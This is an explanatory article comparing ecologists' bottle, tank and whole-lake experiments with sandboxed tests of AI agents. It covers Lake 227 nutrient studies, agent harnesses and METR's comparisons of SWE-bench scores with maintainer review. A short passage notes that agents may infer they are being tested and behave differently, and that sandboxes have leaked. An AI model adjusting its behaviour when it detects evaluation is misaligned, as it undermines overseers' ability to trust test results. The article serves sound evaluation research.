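# Realism and experimental control in sandboxed tests of AI agents

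## Microcosms, mesocosms, field experiments and agent sandboxes

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an email account. Before deploying an agent on real tasks, with real users and real consequences, developers usually test it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can act without affecting real systems or people. Isolation makes the test safe and lets a tester repeat it from the same starting point. But it also removes parts of the deployment setting, some of which may determine how the agent behaves.

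Ecologists face much the same trade-off between realism and control when they use bottles to study a lake. An ecologist can fill thirty bottles and change one factor in half of them, but the bottles have no fish, mud or winter. Since enclosed experiments became common in the 1970s, ecologists have argued over how far to trust them and have measured some of the problems.

### Bottles, tanks and lakes

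A field experiment changes part of nature in place and leaves a similar area alone for comparison. A laboratory experiment moves organisms, water and sediment into a controlled facility. Petersen and Kemp (2008), in *The Role of Enclosed Experimental Ecosystems ("Mesocosms") in Ocean Science*, distinguish where an experiment takes place from whether it is enclosed. A plastic bag hanging in a bay, for example, encloses seawater just as an indoor tank does.

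A microcosm is a small contained experimental ecosystem, such as a bottle of lake water. A mesocosm is a larger one, such as a tank, a pond or a lake enclosure, which preserves more natural conditions but can still be controlled. Ecologists at first called almost every enclosed system a microcosm, and later adopted "mesocosm" to distinguish the larger systems from bench-top ones. Odum (1984), in *The Mesocosm*, urged ecologists to invest more in partly enclosed outdoor set-ups as a bridge between the laboratory and the real world.

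There is no agreed boundary between microcosms and mesocosms. Srivastava, Kolasa and colleagues (2004), in *Are natural microcosms useful model systems for ecology?*, put aquatic microcosms below about 1 litre and mesocosms between 1 and 100 litres. Stewart, Dossena and colleagues (2013), in *Mesocosm Experiments as a Tool for Ecological Climate-Change Research*, allow mesocosms of up to several thousand litres. As a rule of thumb, they place mesocosms between microscale experiments, which may hold under a litre and last under a week, and macroscale ones, which may hold a million litres and last decades. Some of the plastic bags that oceanographers have hung in coastal waters held 1.3 million litres, more than that macroscale figure. Macaulay, Jeppesen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing grand ecological challenges in aquatic ecosystems*, don't use size in their definition and require only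 that a mesocosm replicate a representative natural community or ecosystem under controlled but realistic conditions.

*Implicit scaling in the design of experimental aquatic ecosystems* (Petersen and colleagues, 1999) surveyed 360 published experiments. The median mesocosm held 1.7 cubic metres, much more than a flask but far less than a lake. The median experiment ran for 49 days, which is shorter than a single season.

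A whole-ecosystem experiment deliberately changes an entire natural system, for example by fertilising a lake. The best-known site is the Experimental Lakes Area in northwestern Ontario, which began in 1968 with the watersheds of 46 small lakes and grew to 58, according to the IISD Experimental Lakes Area's *Research at the world's freshwater laboratory*. Its longest-running experiment, on Lake 227, concerns the role of phosphorus in eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae caused by excess nutrients. IISD, the institute that runs the site, reports that scientists there have also studied acid rain, hormones, mercury and microplastics.

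Experiments of different sizes have often depended on one another. Observation alone could not separate the effects of nitrogen and phosphorus on lakes, because the two rise and fall together in nature. Stewart and colleagues note that the most important whole-lake experiments on this question became possible only after extensive intermediate-scale work had supported their central premise. Schindler (1998), in *Whole-Ecosystem Experiments*, still argued that nobody can confidently make accurate management decisions without ecosystem-scale studies. He added that even results from small lakes need a correction before they apply to large ones.

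### Control, realism and generality

In *Multiscale Experiments in Coastal Ecology*, Petersen, Kemp and colleagues (2003) describe choosing an experiment as a balance among control, generality and realism, a scheme they trace to a 1980 paper by Kemp and others. Control here means the ability to link cause to effect and to replicate and repeat an experiment, not the restraint of AI systems. Generality is the range of systems to which the results apply, and realism is how accurately the results mimic nature. Because this definition concerns results and only indirectly appearance, a bare tank can be more realistic than a natural-looking one if it gives a more accurate rate of oxygen use.

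The trade-off between control and realism is partly practical. In the survey of 360 experiments, larger mesocosms had fewer replicates and fewer treatments, and experimenters had less control over the species and physical conditions inside. In field experiments, too, replication tends to fall as plots get bigger. Macaulay and colleagues therefore treat replication as a separate dimension from control and realism.

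Generality trades off against realism in a different way. Petersen and Kemp distinguish generic mesocosms from ecosystem-specific ones. Generic mesocosms are small and artificial, and are meant to test theories about many kinds of ecosystem, while specific ones reproduce the main features of one kind, such as a coral reef. Petersen and Kemp liken the generic design to studying human physiology in a worm and the specific design to studying it in a chimpanzee. Srivastava and colleagues add that artificial microcosms, the simplest systems, can show whether a hypothesised effect is possible, but researchers must study natural communities to learn whether it occurs and matters in nature.

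Writers on AI agents have reached much of this independently. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of industrial agents, describes a trade-off between realism and reproducibility, because more realistic environments contain more randomness, which makes runs harder to repeat exactly. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) adds that realism also raises costs and security concerns. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the conflict with generality. As a simulation grows more complex, it can resemble a realistic system in general but become harder to calibrate to any particular deployment.

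That last work also proposes a crude remedy, multiplying the failure rate in simulation, *p*, by a safety factor, *n*, to estimate the rate in deployment. The factor is larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. A 2 per cent failure rate in simulation and a factor of 5 give an estimate of 10 per cent. The rule at least makes testers quantify their distrust of the simulation. But it does not help with failures that never occur in simulation, because zero times any factor is zero, and a process missing from the sandbox may cause such failures.

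The ecologists Petersen, Kemp and colleagues, who ran tank experiments on estuarine ecosystems for a decade, distinguish two classes of effect in enclosed experiments. A fundamental effect of scale is a change with size or duration that occurs in both the experiment and the real system, such as the effects of water depth. An enclosure artifact occurs only because the experiment has walls. The standard example is algae growing on the sides of a tank. A related quantity is the exchange rate, the speed at which water and its contents pass between the enclosure and the outside, and for an agent the corresponding flow is information.

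### One test run, from start state to score

In computer security, a sandbox restricts the permissions of a program that nobody yet trusts. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, apply the word to the whole experiment around a system and write it as eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Here U is the system under test, E is its environment, and B is the boundary. C is the range of inputs and disturbances that the tester can vary, M is the measuring layer, and I is the means of intervening. A is the set of records that survive the run, and R is the risk that remains.

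Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent will free up space on a company's file server without deleting records that must be kept by law. The tester first sets up the start state, a container (a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs) that holds a copy of the server, a few thousand invented documents and a note listing the protected ones. These contents make up E. B is the container's walls and a blocked internet connection, M is a log of every command, and I is a cut-off switch.

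The model itself only produces text. A harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, sends it the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a request to list a folder, and the harness runs the command inside the container and adds the output to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats, perhaps a hundred times, until the model declares the job finished or reaches the step limit. The harness saves the full sequence of actions and observations, called the trajectory, which goes into A. To score the run, a short program can check whether the protected files still exist, and a person or a second model can read the trajectory for anything the final state doesn't show. The tester then discards the container, starts a fresh copy and runs the task again, perhaps with the note in a less obvious place, which is a change in C. An unknown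 flaw in the container that might let a command escape belongs to R.

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) follows this pattern across 356 tasks. Its harness, OpenHands, connects each model to real tools in a Docker container, which also holds any websites or files the task needs. The saved trajectory is then evaluated.

Such a run never measures the model alone. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists ways the surrounding software changes a score. For example, when the history of a run outgrows the model's input, the harness must drop some of it; in the file-server task, the note about protected records might disappear before the deleting starts. A provider's content filter may reject a request before the model generates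 anything, and a scorer that checks only final answers may record this as the model's failure. If two models score 62 and 58, the gap supports a comparison of the models only if everything around them matched. Zhu and colleagues compare this to testing airfoils in a wind tunnel, where matched conditions make the measurements interpretable but guarantee nothing about untested conditions.

Two agents can also get the same score while behaving differently. One might read the note and spare the protected files, while another deletes the largest files first and misses the protected ones by luck. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) states formally that if two agents have the same score but differ in some property of interest, the score does not identify that property. A tester could tell these two agents apart by moving the note or making the protected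 files large. The practical case for control is that such changes are easy to make in a sandbox and very difficult to make on a company's live server.

### Agent tests ordered by what they keep of deployment

Agent tests can be arranged, like bottles, tanks and lakes, by how much of the real setting remains in them.

| Test | What it keeps of deployment | What the tester still supplies or limits |
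|---|---|---|
| Scripted task with mocked tools | The form of the task and of the tool calls | Every reply from a tool and every other party |
| Self-hosted working services | Software that actually carries out the agent's actions | Data, accounts, colleagues and customers |
| Replay of real use | Requests, files and histories from actual sessions | Whatever follows once the agent departs from the record |
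| Supervised trial with real users | Live people and systems | Participants, permissions and human approval |
| Full deployment | The whole setting | Monitoring and the agent's standing permissions |

A mocked tool is a stand-in that returns a reply either prepared in advance or generated by a language model during the test. Mocks are quick to build, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 31.2 per cent for tests with model-generated tool replies. Self-hosted services take more work. TheAgentCompany, for example, as described in *Memphis* (2026), simulates a software company whose employees the agent has to message. *Memphis* itself uses a hybrid approach, in which a language model simulates the whole environment but the task comes from the messages and receipts of a real deployment.

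Replay is the hardest kind of test to rank by realism. TraceDance, another test that *Memphis* describes, takes decision points from hundreds of thousands of recorded sessions and tests what the agent would do next, without a simulated environment. The material is real, but a recording cannot respond to a new action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* ranks environments by how fully they execute an agent's actions, which puts static logs at the bottom, below mocked tools, isolated tool interfaces, containers and live systems. The table above ranks tests by how much of their content comes from deployment, which puts replay in the middle. Both rankings are defensible, but because they disagree, neither should be read as a single scale of realism. Privacy law also restricts replay. *Empowering Real-World* notes that bank transactions and health records are hard to obtain, and that heavy anonymisation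 can remove small details that matter.

Supervised trials involve real people. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing in which hundreds or thousands of participants use an AI system over several sessions under semi-controlled conditions, and calls the method relatively new in AI evaluation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes moving from its own simulator to such trials in three steps. The first adds uncertainty and tool failures, the second moves selected scenarios to test copies of real applications, and the third tries limited real workflows in which a person approves any action that could have serious consequences.

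A single test can also mix levels of realism. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a method in which the tester assigns each human role to a real person, a replayed record of a person, a set of rules or another agent. A trial might therefore have a real customer and a rule-based manager, so that only the customer's role is realistic.

There is some evidence that the realism of the environment affects results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* found that benchmarks with more faithful environments consistently reported higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less faithful ones testing similar risks. The benchmarks also differed in tasks and scoring, so the comparison cannot show that the environment caused the difference. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an agent with a low failure rate on mocked tools will fail as rarely on working ones.

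Even so, the tests in the upper rows do not replace those in the lower rows. Singh and colleagues, who propose a similar sequence for robots and industrial systems, observe that a field trial cannot recover a software fault that nobody logged, and that a repeatable simulation cannot establish how fast a physical relay responds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends following such stages in order, but holds that the final evidence must come from the environment exposed to the deployment's risks.

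### How far the ecological comparison goes

Nobody working on AI seems to have published a direct comparison of agent sandboxes with microcosms or mesocosms. The closest work is a paper by Cherep and colleagues, which draws on psychology, economics and the study of animal behaviour to argue that evaluators should observe and perturb agents as well as score them. It recommends controlled interventions inside realistic environments, and describes a system that intercepts web pages on their way to an agent and alters prices, ratings or prompts to buy. In a test on a shopping site, agents were far more sensitive than human users to all of these signals. The design resembles a field experiment in that the experimenter alters one factor and leaves the rest of the setting in place. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows another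 idea from biology by treating a tiny language model as a model organism, and states that the model's value lies in being fully observable, not in ecological realism.

Shared terms are weak evidence that findings from ecology apply to agent sandboxes. Nothing grows on the walls of a software container, for example, so a finding about growth on tank walls applies to an agent test only if some process in the test has the same effect. Each mechanism needs its own argument, with evidence from both fields, and the comparison may hold for an experiment's duration but not its size.

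Ecologists enclose their experiments mostly for control, although Stewart and colleagues mention some, such as those on invasive species, that also need containment. Sandboxes for AI agents are always partly for containment. An ecologist who suspects that a tank is too isolated can pump in more water from the estuary. A tester who opens a sandbox to the live internet also gains realism, but gives the agent a way to do harm outside. Sandboxes have leaked even when testers meant to keep them closed.

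The other difference is that an agent can reason about where it is. Algae in a tank respond to the light and nutrients, but not to the fact that they are in an experiment. An agent may infer from file names, dates and the wording of its instructions that it is in a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. Details that an ecologist could safely ignore, because they play no part in the process under study, can then change the result.

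## How an omitted process makes a repeatable result wrong

Repeating an experiment reduces random error. If single runs scatter around their average by σ, the average of *n* runs scatters by σ/√*n*, so a hundred bottle experiments give an estimate ten times as precise as one. But if every bottle lacks the same process, the estimate approaches the wrong value, and adding bottles only makes the experimenter surer of it. Schindler wrote in 1998 that small experiments often give "highly replicable, but spurious, answers". The Lake 227 experiment at the Experimental Lakes Area shows how this happens.

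### Carbon and nitrogen in Lake 227

In a bottle test, a researcher adds nutrients to samples of lake water and measures the growth or photosynthesis of the algae a few hours to a few days later. If the bottles with extra carbon do better than the rest, the algae were short of carbon. In the late 1960s, a popular hypothesis in North America was that carbon limited the overgrowth of algae in lakes, and bottle tests seemed to support it. If it was right, removing phosphorus from sewage would do little to reduce the overgrowth.

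*Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of the idea on a whole lake, Lake 227, which covers 5 hectares and has a mean depth of 4.4 metres. From June 1969 the researchers fertilised it every year for 37 years, keeping the phosphorus nearly constant and reducing the nitrogen in two steps.

| Years | Nitrogen added (kg per year) | Phosphorus added (kg per year) | Ratio by weight | Total nitrogen in the surface water (micrograms per litre) |
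|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249–308 | 21–25 | 12:1 | 825 on average |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 20–24 | about 5:1 | about 1,200 from 1978 |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 24–32 | 0 | slow fall to about 800 |

Algae typically contain about 7 parts of nitrogen to 1 of phosphorus by weight, so the first mixture supplied more than enough nitrogen and left carbon as the nutrient in question. For most of each summer the algae showed signs of extreme carbon shortage, and short bottle tests indicated that carbon was limiting their growth. The lake still produced dense blooms in proportion to its phosphorus, because carbon dioxide kept entering the water from the air. The shortage slowed daily photosynthesis, but the algae accumulated until they ran short of phosphorus. The bottle tests correctly detected the carbon shortage but left out the supply from the air that made up for it.

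The correction took longer with nitrogen. Within weeks of the first cut in 1975, nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) appeared, which convert dissolved nitrogen gas into a form that living things can use. From 1990 the researchers added no nitrogen, yet the average mass of algae did not differ significantly among the three periods. That mass varied from 1.5 to 39 grams per cubic metre between years, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected. But the lake stayed highly eutrophic, contrary to what advocates of nitrogen control would have predicted.

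In 2004 and 2005 the bacteria fixed about 2 grams of nitrogen per square metre a year, the highest rate in the 37 years. Over 5 hectares that is about 100 kilograms, close to the 110 kilograms a year that the researchers had added before 1990. Yet fixation in any one year met only a small part of the algae's needs, according to *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012). Much of the rest was nitrogen from earlier years, which had sunk with dead algae and was returning from the sediment. A bottle test that lasts a few days leaves out both the sediment and the years over which nitrogen accumulates. It can mislead even if the bottle contains nitrogen-fixing bacteria, because they take up dissolved nitrogen when it is available, although they can eventually reach the same mass without it.

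Other lakes at the site gave similar results. Researchers divided Lake 226 with a plastic curtain, which leaked at times. *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* recounts that from 1973 to 1980 they added carbon and nitrogen to both halves but phosphorus to just one, and only that half produced large blooms. In Lake 304, they added all three nutrients for two years, left out phosphorus for the next two and then restored it. The algae rose, fell and rose again.

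Algae levels in Lake 227 depended on predators as well as phosphorus. In 1993 and 1994 the researchers added pike, which had eliminated the small fish by 1996. The small fish had kept water fleas in check. Without them, the water fleas multiplied and grazed the algae down to their lowest level in the experiment, even though the phosphorus additions continued as before. The nitrogen-fixing bacteria regained their dominance the next year. Bottle tests also leave out predators, so they would not have shown this effect.

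### Proximate and ultimate limitation

To explain why bottle tests and lakes give different results, Schindler uses a distinction that the ecologist Peter Vitousek and others proposed in 2010. Adding a proximate limiting nutrient increases growth in the short term. An ultimate limiting nutrient controls the productivity and plant mass of an ecosystem over the long term. In Lake 227 in midsummer, nitrogen was the proximate limiting nutrient and phosphorus the ultimate one. A bottle test can identify the proximate nutrient correctly, but restoring a lake takes years and depends on the ultimate nutrient, so it is a mistake to base restoration decisions on the bottle result.

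Schindler imagines lake scientists who visit Lake 227 in midsummer with standard bottles and mesocosms, unaware of its history. They would find extreme nitrogen limitation and recommend cutting the nitrogen supply, even though people were adding only phosphorus to the lake and the excess phosphorus had caused the nitrogen shortage. Averaging many such tests would not correct the error. A well-known meta-analysis found that adding nitrogen and phosphorus together almost always produced more algae than adding either alone, but Schindler points out that its experiments lasted only 7 days on average.

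Most tests also add nutrients, whereas restoring a lake means removing them, and removing them does not simply reverse the effects of adding them. After years of pollution, the sediment holds phosphorus and keeps releasing it after the inflow stops. Schindler cites cases in which such effects delayed full recovery by 10 to 40 years. A manager who expected a lake to respond as fast as a bottle might conclude after five years that phosphorus control had failed.

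Mistaking proximate for ultimate limitation could be expensive. Schindler cites an estimate that controlling both nutrients in the Baltic Sea to meet European Union rules would cost 3.1 billion euros, roughly seven to fifteen times the 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone. Removing both from the city of Winnipeg's sewage would cost four to eight times as much as removing phosphorus. The extra spending in the Baltic would be wasted only if controlling phosphorus alone would work there, and nobody has run an experiment like Lake 227's on a sea. Governments have acted on the view that nitrogen needs to be controlled. The University of Alberta's *Scientists urge governments to decrease phosphorus inputs to reduce algal blooms* (2016) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency planned to work with states on controlling both nutrients, and that New Zealand had capped nitrogen, with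 no defined limit on phosphorus, in the catchment of its largest lake.

### The dispute over small experiments

The ecologist Stephen Carpenter argued in 1996 that microcosm experiments have limited relevance for the study of communities and ecosystems. Schindler supported this view in 1998 with comparisons from the Experimental Lakes Area. He argued that experiments in small containers exclude predators and nocturnal animals, end before slow organisms and chemical cycles respond, and cut the open water off from the shore and the surrounding land. He allowed that a cleverly designed container might mimic the major processes, but said that an experimenter can hardly detect a problem of scale without comparing the container directly with a whole ecosystem.

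Drenner and Mazumder (1999) replied in a comment that reused Carpenter's title, *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology*. They argued that there was little evidence that microcosms were disconnected from natural lakes, and they defended the role of microcosms in research and in training graduate students.

Schindler admits that his group's early mesocosms, or enclosures, at the Experimental Lakes Area had the wrong size and shape and behaved unlike whole lakes. To produce blooms of nitrogen-fixing bacteria like those in the fertilised lakes, an enclosure needed a thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and cold deep water. The thermocline slowed the return of nitrogen from the sediment to the sunlit layer. A small experiment could therefore reproduce the effect once it included the relevant process, but the researchers knew what to reproduce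 from observing whole lakes.

Spivak, Vanni and Mette, in *Moving on up* (2011), tested the effect of size directly. They filled 48 enclosures with water from one pond in Ohio, ranging from 4-litre plastic containers through tanks and suspended bags to experimental ponds of 500,000 litres. Half the enclosures received a single dose of nitrogen and phosphorus, and the team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, for 7 days. Volume and shape had generally weak and inconsistent effects on chlorophyll. On average the dose increased chlorophyll about fourfold, close to the roughly 3.5-fold increase in 359 earlier freshwater experiments. The researchers concluded that results from small nutrient experiments are probably relevant to large-scale processes such as eutrophication.

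One of their results is stronger than the word "weak" suggests. After the first two days, volume accounted for 23 to 53 per cent of the variance in the ratio of chlorophyll with added nutrients to chlorophyll without them, and the 4-litre containers generally responded least. Those containers also stood indoors under artificial light, so their size may not be the reason. The differences were small from 20 litres upwards, and this part of the result supports the authors' case.

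Schindler replied that a 7-day experiment had included no whole-ecosystem measurements and had left out nitrogen fixation and recycling. The first point is debatable, since a 500,000-litre pond is bigger than many natural ponds. The second is right. An equally important limitation is that every enriched enclosure received both nutrients, so the experiment could not show which one limited the algae, even for a week. Schindler's reply therefore rules out extending the result to eutrophication policy, but it does not refute the measured result that the first week's response to a dose of both nutrients varies little with volume above about 20 litres. Spivak and colleagues themselves restrict their conclusions mainly to simple, direct effects over the time in which algae grow, and say that slower and indirect processes may depend more on scale.

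Their result also counts against treating size as a substitute for realism. A 7-day test in the largest pond would have missed the slow build-up of nitrogen, just as the bottle tests did. An experiment needs to include the process that determines the answer and run long enough for that process to take effect.

### The case against controlling phosphorus alone

Phosphorus control may not be enough everywhere, even though the bottle tests failed. Paerl (2016) notes that it has reduced harmful blooms in many lakes but not in others, and that in whole-lake experiments nitrogen and phosphorus together often stimulate blooms more than either does alone. He proposes a mechanism that may matter more than the Lake 227 account suggests. Phosphorus accumulates in sediment, while nitrogen can escape to the air through denitrification, in which bacteria convert nitrate into gas. If fixation cannot replace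 the lost nitrogen, the lake stays short of it, and cutting nitrogen would reduce the algae further.

Schindler answers that Lake 227 lost little nitrogen to the air, and that critics had relied on the first few years of experiments, when nitrogen was still building up. One lake that received only phosphorus had received much less of it than the lakes used for comparison. These are good answers to the particular comparisons, but he acknowledges that none of the other phosphorus-only experiments ran long enough to show the full response. The Lake 227 experiment ran for decades, but the lake had first received nitrogen fertiliser for 21 years, and some of that nitrogen could have remained in its sediment. Two critics, Scott and McCarthy, argued in 2011 that fixation had not offset the decline in the lake's nitrogen after 1990. The measurements in the table show that nitrogen declined, but they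 do not show that the algae declined with it.

The argument from slow recovery can also be used to dismiss too much contrary evidence. In Little Mere, a shallow English lake, algae had not measurably decreased 12 years after managers reduced the phosphorus supply. Schindler attributes such cases to phosphorus returning from the sediment, and he may be right about many of them. But if every failure is attributed to not waiting long enough, finding an exception would take decades of monitoring. Schindler and colleagues are themselves cautious about estuaries, because scarce trace metals may slow the nitrogen-fixing bacteria there and layers of salty water change how nutrients circulate. Lake 227 is strong evidence against inferring a long-term remedy from a short-term shortage, but weaker evidence about which remedy a particular estuary needs.

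### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Tests of coding agents often omit a process too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It scores each proposed change, or patch, by running automatic tests taken from the original human solution. These tests are quick and give the same result for the same patch every time. In the projects themselves, however, a patch must also satisfy a maintainer, who is responsible for the code and decides whether to merge the patch into the main version.

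METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38 per cent of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

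The automatic score missed faults in all four passing patches. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other problems of code quality. Only one failed to do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. Four patches is a very small sample, though, and even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of that size would contain no mergeable patches about one time in sixteen.

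The second comparison was larger and used real maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. METR used this figure to account for disagreement among maintainers and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a raw rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the automatic score was still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' acceptance rate, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

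METR also expressed the gap as task length. When graded automatically, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That length fell to about 8 minutes when the grade was based on the maintainers' decisions. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have changed.

Maintainers rejected passing patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code or failure to fix the original problem. Only code quality is clearly a requirement that the benchmark omits. When a patch passes without fixing the problem, the tests have missed something they were meant to check. METR had also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in its earlier study, so the comparison was lenient on that point. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly rose, but many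 patches that would once have failed the automatic tests now failed only on code quality, so the automatic score improved more than the acceptance rate did.

The processes omitted from the Lake 227 comparison made up for a shortage, but the effect of maintainer review is less simple. Review can lower the success rate by blocking bad patches, or raise it by telling authors how to improve them. METR's study restored only the blocking, because reviewers could reject a patch but the agent had no chance to respond, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable code, and suggests that better instructions or feedback might remove many of the faults. An agent's success rate after a round of comments would need to be measured separately, and could be well above its one-attempt rate.

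Merging is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software run faster, and found that projects merged 41 per cent of agents' changes and 80 per cent of people's. Among changes that a reviewer had approved, the rates were 95 and 96 per cent. Without approval, projects merged 12 per cent of agents' changes and 61 per cent of people's, so part of the overall gap may reflect trust in the contributor. A merge also did not show that the code was faster. For most merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have detected the improvement.

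Automatic tests can also err in the other direction, by rejecting good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it in 1 of 27 problems, too rarely to offset the gap it had measured.

Newer benchmarks try to add the missing review to the test, much as the lake researchers added a thermocline to their enclosures. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes asking more than 20 maintainers to define what "mergeable" means in their own projects. The resulting scoring guide weights each requirement, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Cognition reports 81 per cent fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark. The guide makes the maintainers' standards repeatable,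 but it still grades a finished submission and leaves out the exchange of comments that might have improved it.

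## Effects of size, duration and complexity

Spivak and colleagues found that the volume of an enclosure had little effect on how much algae grew in the first week. Other results do change with the size or duration of an experiment. An experimenter who has measured a fundamental effect of scale, such as that of water depth, can correct for it, but applying an effect caused by the enclosure itself to the real system would introduce an error.

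A single tank cannot separate the two, so Petersen and colleagues built tanks of several sizes and shapes at the University of Maryland and compared the results with measurements from Chesapeake Bay, the estuary the tanks represented.

### Fifteen tanks and two predictions about depth

The team built three cylindrical tanks for each of five combinations of depth and radius. If they had only built larger copies of one shape, depth, width and volume would have increased together, and they couldn't have told which one caused a change. In the design below, tanks A, C and E have the same depth, tanks B, C and D have the same proportions, and two pairs have the same volume.

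| Tank | Volume (cubic metres) | Depth (metres) | Radius (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| D | 10 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| E | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Each tank started with unfiltered water and 10 centimetres of mixed sediment from the bay. Lamps gave 12 hours of light a day, and rotating blades stirred the water to imitate the tide. The experiments ran for four to six weeks, some with plentiful nutrients and some with scarce ones. The main measurement was gross primary productivity, the total rate at which the algae produced oxygen.

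Light enters a tank through the surface. A square metre of surface receives the same light whether the water below it is half a metre deep or two metres deep. If light limits the algae, productivity per square metre should therefore be the same in every tank:

P_area = C₁

The water under one square metre has a volume of *z* cubic metres, where *z* is the depth in metres, so productivity per cubic metre should fall with depth:

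P_vol = C₁ / *z*

Nutrients are dissolved throughout the water, and in a well-mixed tank every cubic metre holds the same amount. If nutrients limit the algae, productivity per cubic metre should be constant, and productivity per square metre should rise with depth:

P_vol = C₂ and P_area = C₂*z*

The results fitted both predictions. During the low-nutrient experiment, the team added a single dose of nutrients, and the tanks temporarily shifted towards the light-limited pattern. This strongly supports the explanation, because only the nutrient supply changed. Whether depth matters therefore depends on the nutrient supply and on how the results are measured. An ecologist who had run only the low-nutrient tanks, and measured only per cubic metre, would have reported no effect of depth.

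### What carried over to Chesapeake Bay

Algae in temperate estuaries tend to run short of light in spring and of nutrients in summer, so the team compared its light-limited results with spring measurements from the bay and its tributaries. It fitted the curve C/*z* to the tank data alone, then to the tank and field data together. The two values of C were almost identical for productivity. They were also almost identical for zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that eat algae, assuming that food rather than predators limited their mass.

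The match between the two values is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field data could hardly have changed the result. An ordinary least-squares fit of C/*z* weights each measurement in proportion to 1/*z*², so a half-metre tank has a hundred times the influence of a 5-metre stretch of bay. How close the field measurements lie to the curve matters more. Measurements from one tributary, the Patuxent, lie some way off it, and Petersen and colleagues expected considerable scatter if they added more estuaries, which differ in many ways besides depth.

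In the tanks, nitrogen recycling, the return of nitrogen from the sediment to the water, declined with depth and closely followed an inverse curve. That curve predicted recycling in the bay poorly. The general pattern there was similar, but the magnitudes differed. The researchers suggest two reasons. They had mixed the sediment just before each experiment, which may have increased the early release of nitrogen, and their stirring was much less realistic at the bottom than in open water. The decline with depth may therefore be fundamental, and the amount of nitrogen released partly an artifact of the experiment. The tank data alone did not reveal this problem, since the curve fitted them well for all three quantities.

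### How long an experiment stays realistic

The team also added bay anchovies, small fish that eat zooplankton, to the tanks of 1 and 10 cubic metres. In a 30-day experiment the fish grew faster in tanks with more water per square metre of wall, and in the 10-cubic-metre tanks they grew about as fast as wild anchovies of similar size. In a simulation, most of the difference came from encounters with the wall, which made feeding less efficient. In a 74-day experiment the fish grew much more slowly. The researchers think the fish ran short of food in the second half, because the zooplankton could not reproduce as fast as they were eaten. They concluded that growth was realistic in tanks of at least 10 cubic metres for at most 30 days.

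The limits of that window are approximate because the team tested no volume between 1 and 10 cubic metres and no duration between 30 and 74 days. The longer experiment also had four fish per cubic metre instead of two, and the extra fish may have used up the food sooner. A lightly stocked tank might therefore stay realistic for longer than 30 days.

Salt marsh experiments had the opposite problem and needed a minimum duration. The team planted six sloping tanks, each 6 metres long, and kept them for five years. For the first two years the plants grew much faster than plants in natural marshes usually do, perhaps because the disturbed sediment was rich in nutrients and the plants had plenty of light and bare ground. Growth then fell into the natural range. Most marsh experiments last only days or weeks, so they end during this period of fast growth, which is an artifact of the recent setup.

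A marsh plant takes about three months to turn over its mass, so two years covers only eight turnovers. Algae turn over in 1.4 days and complete eight turnovers in 11 days. When Petersen and colleagues plotted time in turnovers, the algae and the marsh plants showed similar patterns of boom and decline. They advise that many experiments run for a whole number of generations of the dominant organism, at least one or two. The marsh tanks suggest that one or two generations can be too short if the experiment starts with a disturbance.

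Adding complexity sometimes made no difference. Some of the marsh tanks had three plant species and others had nine, but the number of species had no significant effect on any function the team measured, including the removal of nutrients from groundwater. With only six tanks, the team could have missed a moderate effect.

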